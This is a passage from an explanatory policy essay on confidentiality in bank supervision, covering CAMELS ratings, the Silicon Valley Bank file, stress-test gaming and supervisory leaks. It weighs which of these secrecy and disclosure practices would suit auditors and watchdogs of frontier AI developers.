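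Another argument is that bad news about a bank can become true because people act on it. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $10 billion. It has $1 billion in cash, and loans that will bring in $10 billion if it waits for repayment but only 80% of that if it has to sell them quickly. The bank can pay everyone in the end. But if depositors withdraw more than $5 billion at once, it has to sell so many loans at a loss that it can't fully repay the remaining depositors.

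Federal insurance normally covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank. A depositor with more than that would have reason to withdraw the excess on hearing of a bad rating, even if she thought the bank was sound, because others might withdraw their money first.

Publishing bad news doesn't always cause a run. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors published stress-test results showing that 10 of 19 large banks together needed about $75 billion in new capital. The results calmed investors. But the government had promised to supply any capital that the banks couldn't raise privately, and it makes no such promise to a bank that gets a bad rating.

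Secrecy also protects customers. Examination files name borrowers and describe their debts, and those people never agreed to an inspection. That is a strong reason to remove names before releasing a document, but it doesn't justify hiding the bank's rating.

### What the public can see

Investors and depositors don't have to judge a bank blindly, because other laws require publication of much of the information they need.

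| Record | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Quarterly financial reports | Anyone |
| Stress tests of the largest banks, with each bank's projected losses in an imagined recession | Anyone |
| Formal enforcement orders | Anyone, though the agency can delay publication if it would seriously threaten the bank |
| Ratings for serving local communities, including poorer areas | Anyone; a confidential section holds customers' names and private sources |
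| Examination reports and CAMELS ratings | The bank, its supervisors and people whom the rules allow |
| Warnings that fall short of a formal order | The same |

The public can therefore see a bank's accounts and how a serious dispute with its supervisor ends, but not the years of warnings that may have come first. The community ratings show that supervisors can publish a judgement about a named bank while keeping the most sensitive evidence separate. These ratings cover how a bank serves its customers rather than whether it might fail, so publishing them is less likely to frighten depositors.

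### Professional secrecy at the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the euro area's largest banks directly since 2014. It can demand information from them and from companies that do work for them. Under EU law, they can't refuse by citing a duty of professional secrecy, and handing over the information doesn't breach that duty.

ECB staff must keep confidential information secret even after they leave their jobs. As a rule, they may disclose it only as summaries or totals that don't identify a bank. The law makes exceptions for criminal cases and for exchanges with other authorities. It also allows disclosure in civil lawsuits after a bank has failed, except for information about outsiders who tried to rescue it.

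The EU's Court of Justice has limited how much of a supervisor's file counts as confidential. In *Baumeister* (2018), an investor who had lost money in a fraudulent German investment firm wanted the regulator's records. The court held that information is confidential only if it isn't public and releasing it would probably harm someone's interests or the system of supervision. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless whoever relies on the secrecy shows that they still matter commercially. The case involved investment law, but banking law has similar secrecy rules. In *Buccioni* (2018), the court allowed a former customer of a failed Italian bank to seek the supervisor's documents for a possible lawsuit if he could show why they were likely to be relevant.

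American law relies more on the type of document to decide what stays confidential. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee harm before withholding a record, but exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers bank supervision records, has no five-year presumption. Brookings describes researchers who could not get supervisory records more than a century old. In 2026, the OCC and FDIC proposed allowing the release of such records after 25 years.

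The ECB also publishes more about its current judgements. It lists the extra capital each bank has to hold because of its particular risks, which gives investors a clue to the supervisor's opinion of that bank, but it keeps the overall scores behind those decisions secret.

### Checking a bank's models

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan or to estimate how much money they could lose in a recession. Examiners mostly check whether a bank has tested its models properly, and rarely rebuild the models themselves. They therefore need the bank's list of models, its test reports and access to the people who wrote them.

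The current principles are in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which the three agencies issued together in April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 and applies mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A sound bank, under these principles, has its models challenged by experts who understand them, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get them changed. These experts look at three things:

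- whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense;
- whether its predictions match what happened;
- whether it still works as customers and markets change.

For example, if a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the number would usually be between about 172 and 228. A bank that saw 290 defaults would have to find out whether the model was wrong or a recession had hit many borrowers at once.

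Banks often buy models from other companies, which may refuse to show them the code or data. SR 26-2 says banks should still learn how such a model works and compare its results with actual outcomes. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) says this is demanding for small banks, which have little bargaining power over a large supplier.

Examiners can't criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. They can act only if poor management of its models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), published when SR 26-2 was issued, announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on how banks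 use these systems.

Supervisors in other countries cover different sets of models. According to CRA, Canada's guidance treats almost any algorithm that turns data into a result as a model, including AI. The ECB's guide is backed by binding law and has a section on machine learning, but it covers only the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need.

### What examiners ask about AI

Examiners didn't wait for new guidance before asking about the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. A Reuters report in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* describes questions that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking in routine examinations by June 2026. Examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and the screening of customers against sanctions lists. They also asked:

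- whether a tool could read or infer data beyond what the bank allowed;
- whether the bank could shut the tool down, and who had the authority to do it;
- how the bank checked its AI suppliers and their subcontractors;
- what the bank would do if a supplier suffered a security breach.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed models or relied on AI agents for cyber defence. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack or failure. Both reports depend on anonymous sources. The public still doesn't know how any particular bank answered.

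State examiners received their own guide in September. Pape reports that it includes questions to ask, documents to request and tiers for sorting AI uses by risk.

In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners. Its title is the term that a recent executive order adopted for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) bases the level of risk on what could happen if a system fails, not on how advanced it is. A simple program that can make payments may need tighter controls than a powerful model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no binding requirements for banks. It suggests that a bank might record what each system is for, which data it may use, what it may do and when a person has to approve its actions.

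An examiner can demand every such record from the bank, but the bank may know little about how its supplier trained or tested the model. Under the Bank Service Company Act, federal agencies can also examine services that outside companies perform for banks. Seifert warns that the agencies would need much more capacity to use this power widely.

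## What has secrecy cost in bank supervision, and would its rules suit AI?

Secrecy encourages bankers to speak frankly, but it also hides examiners' mistakes. Some files have still leaked, through staff or through hacked email.

### The Silicon Valley Bank file

Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, along with letters and ratings that would normally have stayed secret.

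Investors could already have worked out that the bank was weak. Its accounts showed paper losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, against equity of about $16 billion. Insurance covered less than a tenth of its deposits.

Outsiders could not have known how much the supervisors knew. The bank had 31 open warnings from examiners, about three times as many as similar banks. Six of them, from November 2021, concerned its plans for a sudden loss of deposits, yet examiners kept rating its liquidity satisfactory. In 2022, when the bank's own model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, its managers changed the model's assumptions so that the measured risk shrank.

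The file also shows when examiners acted. In *Good Intentions — Bad Results*, Tahyar points to a formal warning, dated 15 November 2022, about the bank's interest-rate simulations. By then the Federal Reserve had raised rates six times in eight months, and the bank failed 115 days later. Tahyar, a lawyer who advises large banks, suspects that supervisors were equally late at other banks, but she can't prove it because those banks' files aren't public. She has invited the agencies to prove her wrong by publishing anonymous totals of their interest-rate warnings from that period.

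Even the public record on Silicon Valley Bank is incomplete. Barr's review gave prominence to speeches that his predecessor, Randal Quarles, had made to supervisory staff. Tahyar rejects the idea that those speeches led supervisors to miss the danger. When she requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, officials refused on the grounds that they were "pre-decisional". Officials therefore chose which evidence about their own performance the public could see.

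Publishing each warning when examiners issued it might have started the run sooner. But in November 2021 interest rates were still near zero and the bonds had lost little value. The bank would have found it much easier to pay its depositors then than it did in 2023, though nobody can say whether it would have survived.

Secrecy also hurts banks when they think an examiner is wrong, because they can't argue their case in public. By Tahyar's count, only one of the 17 final appeal decisions published in 2024 went even partly in a bank's favor. In that case, the FDIC improved a rating from 4 to 3. Examiners may have been right in the other 16 cases, but outsiders can't tell because they can't read the examination reports.

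### Opening the files after a delay

Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, proposed several remedies in an essay for Brookings. The most extreme is to abolish the special secrecy of supervisory files. A milder one is to publish ratings or redacted reports. The third is to stop destroying old records and release everything after a delay. The Federal Reserve does this with its discussions of interest rates, which it releases after five years. Conti-Brown would prefer a delay of years but would accept decades.

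Tahyar suggests releasing files after 35 years. By then the managers and examiners named in them would have left their jobs, so the release couldn't move markets or affect how they behave. She also wants the agencies to publish anonymous totals and their internal manuals now. Gannon and colleagues, who usually disagree with one another about bank policy, agree that secrecy often protects supervisors rather than banks. They would still keep trade secrets and national security matters confidential.

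Supervisors again reply that disclosure would make bankers less candid. If a risk manager's doubts were published after five years, she might still be working at the same bank. The 25-year delay that the OCC and FDIC proposed in 2026 largely meets that objection. Records released after 25 years would help historians but would come too late for a legislator investigating a recent bank failure.

A failure could be grounds for releasing the file sooner. When a bank's collapse costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, federal law requires an inspector general to review how the agency supervised the bank. The letters behind that review stay confidential unless the agency releases them, as the Federal Reserve did in 2023. A law for AI could go further and require the release of the relevant part of a developer's file after a serious incident, once the developer has fixed any flaw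 that attackers could use.

### Leaks through people

In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York left for Goldman Sachs, where he advised banks. A former colleague passed him confidential supervisory documents, and he shared them at Goldman. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and neither went to prison. New York State's financial regulator fined Goldman $50 million in 2015. In August 2016 the Federal Reserve fined it another $36.3 million, finding that staff had also used confidential supervisory information in presentations meant to win clients.

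The documents were valuable to Goldman because it was selling advice to the banks they described. AI evaluators may face the same temptation, since a developer would pay well to hire someone who had just spent months working inside a competitor.

Leaks can also be harder to punish than the rules suggest. Gannon and colleagues describe an FDIC employee who stole copies of banks' wind-down plans. The court held that she had deprived the agency only of the thumb drives she stored them on. Prosecutors dropped the case after a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that distinguished the government's regulatory interests from its property. Other criminal laws still cover examiners who disclose what they learn, so a legislature writing secrecy rules for AI would do better to prohibit disclosure directly.

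Some leaks may come from regulators. Tahyar counts at least 26 leaks of supervisory information to the press since the 2008 financial crisis, and accuses regulators of leaking when it suits them. She keeps the examples on file but hasn't published them, so readers have to trust her count.

### The hacked mailboxes and the industry's answer

In February 2025 the OCC found that an intruder was reading its staff's email through an administrator's account. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been able to access about 150,000 messages from roughly 100 officials' accounts since mid-2023. In April the OCC told Congress that the messages included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. In response, JPMorgan Chase and BNY cut back what they sent to the OCC electronically.

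The July 2026 statement in which the three federal agencies accepted on-site reading came more than a year after that notice to Congress, as ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) points out. A week later, the American Bankers Association and other trade groups released their own guide, published by SIFMA. It draws on a survey of financial institutions and distinguishes three ways of sharing:

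- sending a file to the regulator, which creates a copy the bank no longer controls;
- letting examiners view the file on the bank's own systems, by screen-sharing or at its offices;
- explaining the matter aloud, with no document.

The guide says viewing should become normal for all sensitive material, including a bank's AI models, their data sources and their testing records. It also says banks should not provide succession plans at all, and should withhold penetration test results and detailed network diagrams where an attacker could do serious damage with them. This goes much further than the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC did, since they kept the right to read all of these.

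When examiners view documents without keeping copies, hackers have less to steal from the regulator, but the bank gains some control over the inspection. The guide recommends applications that record each view, so the bank's managers could learn which documents interest the examiners. Spoken briefings leave even less of a record. If Silicon Valley Bank had only described its interest-rate model aloud, the 2023 review might have been unable to show how the bank's managers changed the assumptions.

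### Does publishing a test invite gaming?

The Federal Reserve uses its yearly stress tests of large banks to help set the capital each one must hold. For years it published the recession scenarios and the results but described its models only in general terms. It feared that if banks knew the exact formulas, they would choose assets whose risks the formulas underestimate.

Suppose a model applies a 2% recession loss to home loans with a down payment of at least 20%, and a 5% loss to all others. A bank that has been requiring 30% down can lower that to 20%, lend to riskier borrowers at higher interest, and look as safe as before. If every bank does this, they will all have the same hidden weakness.

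Banks replied that the secret models made their capital requirements swing unpredictably from year to year. They also argued that a formula that determines a legal requirement is in effect a rule, which agencies must normally publish for comment. Several trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its models and proposed to take public comment on them and on the scenarios. Barr, still a governor, voted against the plan and warned that banks could game the test. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze until 2027 the capital requirements that depend on the test, to allow time for the comments to influence the models.

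The banks' victory doesn't show that gaming is harmless. Older evidence comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies the government rescued in 2008, whose regulator had published its stress-test model in full. Economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston later found that the regulator had left key equations unchanged for years while the mortgage market changed, so the model badly underestimated defaults. A published test can therefore fail without anyone gaming it, if publication makes it slow to update.

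Timing can limit gaming. The Federal Reserve has traditionally announced each year's stress-test scenarios in February and applied them to the assets banks held at the end of the previous December, so banks learned the scenarios too late to rearrange those assets. An AI auditor could similarly have a developer commit to a particular model before she publishes her questions. The questions could be used only once, but the public could check the test.

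### How AI companies differ from banks

| | American banks | Developers of the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Examiners can demand any record | Strong powers in the EU; mostly voluntary access in the US |
| Trained staff | Generations of career examiners | Few officials with experience of examining models |
| Standard accounts | Quarterly reports in a common format | No agreed format for reporting safety |
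| Number of firms | More than 4,000 | A few dozen at most |
| Speed of change | Usually gradual, with sudden crises | New models every few months |
| Effect of bad news | Can cause the failure it predicts | Can cost customers and investment |

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI developers signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), the accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. A June executive order covers early government access to models, for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) criticises the secrecy of the resulting framework, whereas banks know the rules under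 which examiners read their files.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) adds that the framework seems to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and file incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

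Governments could hire examiners, but specialists in advanced AI are scarce and expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours private auditors partly so that oversight doesn't depend entirely on officials' expertise. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants government examiners to come first, with accredited private firms helping only once their market can resist capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they inspect. ARI's order is safer if the government can recruit the staff. If it can't, examiners would struggle to interpret what they read, even with the right to read everything.

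Bank examiners can also compare a bank's figures with those of thousands of others, because the banks all follow the same accounting rules. AI examiners have no such baseline. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI oversight still needs a written standard and auditors who check each developer against it.

The small number of developers makes it easier to assign each one a dedicated team. But it weakens a compromise that works for banks, which is to publish totals without naming individual banks. Publishing the number of warnings across 4,000 banks doesn't identify any of them. If a regulator announced that two of five developers had failed to fix the same weakness, customers and journalists would soon work out which two.

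Banks change more slowly than AI developers, yet supervisors were still too slow with Silicon Valley Bank. Kwon and Casper (2026) warn that one-off assessments miss later changes to the systems developers use internally. In a letter to the Treasury, Senator Jim Banks asked how a new watchdog would deal with models that companies use but never announce, since unreleased models were involved in the summer's break-ins (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

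The best argument for hiding a bank's rating hardly applies to AI. If customers leave a developer after a bad safety rating, its safeguards don't get weaker and the remaining customers don't lose their savings. A heavily indebted developer might lose its funding, but most companies run that risk when they publish bad news. A regulator could therefore publish an overall judgement on a developer much more safely than on a bank, while withholding details of flaws that attackers could exploit.

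The delay before opening a file could also be shorter for AI than for banks. Critics of bank secrecy talk of delays lasting decades mainly because bankers and examiners have long careers. A training method may lose most of its commercial value within a few years, as rivals discover it or find a better one. Instructions for building a weapon remain dangerous for much longer, so different parts of a file would need different delays.

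### The plan for a watchdog like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms under SEC supervision. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar body for AI. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, under which an independent regulator would report to the SEC. Developers had complained about improvised interventions. In June, for example, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models.

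Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a version days earlier. In it, independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay, and government laboratories would help design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Lawfare.

Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by late August, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports. In mid-September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. When he announced the voluntary accord two weeks later, he said he was considering a 10-person safety board but did not name any members.

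FINRA's model would suit confidential inspection in some ways, because FINRA can bar brokers who refuse to hand over records and, as a private body, is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. But its power depends on a federal law that makes nearly all brokers join. An AI watchdog would need a comparable law, or developers could resign to avoid uncomfortable questions. The watchdog's governance would also matter more than FINRA's does, because industry seats on its board could let a developer's closest rivals learn its most valuable secrets.

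Critics disagree about who should hold the power. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a self-regulatory body as part of the system but not as a substitute for public oversight. Gadinis objects to having the watchdog supervised by an official the president could dismiss. He writes that the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since a Supreme Court decision in June.

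Gadinis prefers the approach taken in international accounting standards. The profession set up a standards committee in 1973, which operated like a private club for its first quarter century. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, the full-time members of a new board gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009. These changes protect the independence of the people who write the standards, but leave open who pays the auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, sees a conflict of interest when developers choose their own auditors, and would require liability insurance so that the insurers judging the risk have their own money at stake.

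### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Anthropic has said it will give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as an employee, and cites bank supervision as a model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the plan omits the features that make bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. Supervisors can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally block a dividend or freeze a product. The paper proposes a team in each company with independent funding and the authority to halt a defined set of actions.

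Its account of funding needs a correction, because banks pay for much of their supervision. The OCC is funded mainly by fees from the banks it oversees. The fees are compulsory, so a bank angry with its examiners can't simply stop paying, but it can sometimes change regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also depended on fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests binding developers to multi-year agreements that cover both funding and access, including access to unreleased models. An evaluator would then have less reason to fear losing either over an unwelcome finding.

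Overseers can lose their independence for reasons other than money. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks where they were stationed, and quoted one who had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks. Those examiners had legal powers and didn't need an invitation from the banks. AI evaluators without these protections have more reason to please the companies that give them access.

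Charnock and colleagues recognise the danger but think continuous assessment is probably already justified, because it would let evaluators investigate new concerns promptly and check whether fixes last. They suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the company should periodically review the findings. They cite the American nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It also limits how long an inspector may stay at one site. Rotation has greater drawbacks at an AI company than at a power plant, because each newcomer has to learn the company's private tools and becomes one more person who knows its secrets.

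An evaluator may not need to work at the company. Bennett argues that extensive rights to information, continuous monitoring and deep knowledge of one company are essential, while being based on site is optional. Remote access would reduce the friendships formed through daily contact that Beim worried about. But it would also require a permanent connection to the company's most sensitive systems, which would be an attractive target for hackers like those who read the OCC's email.
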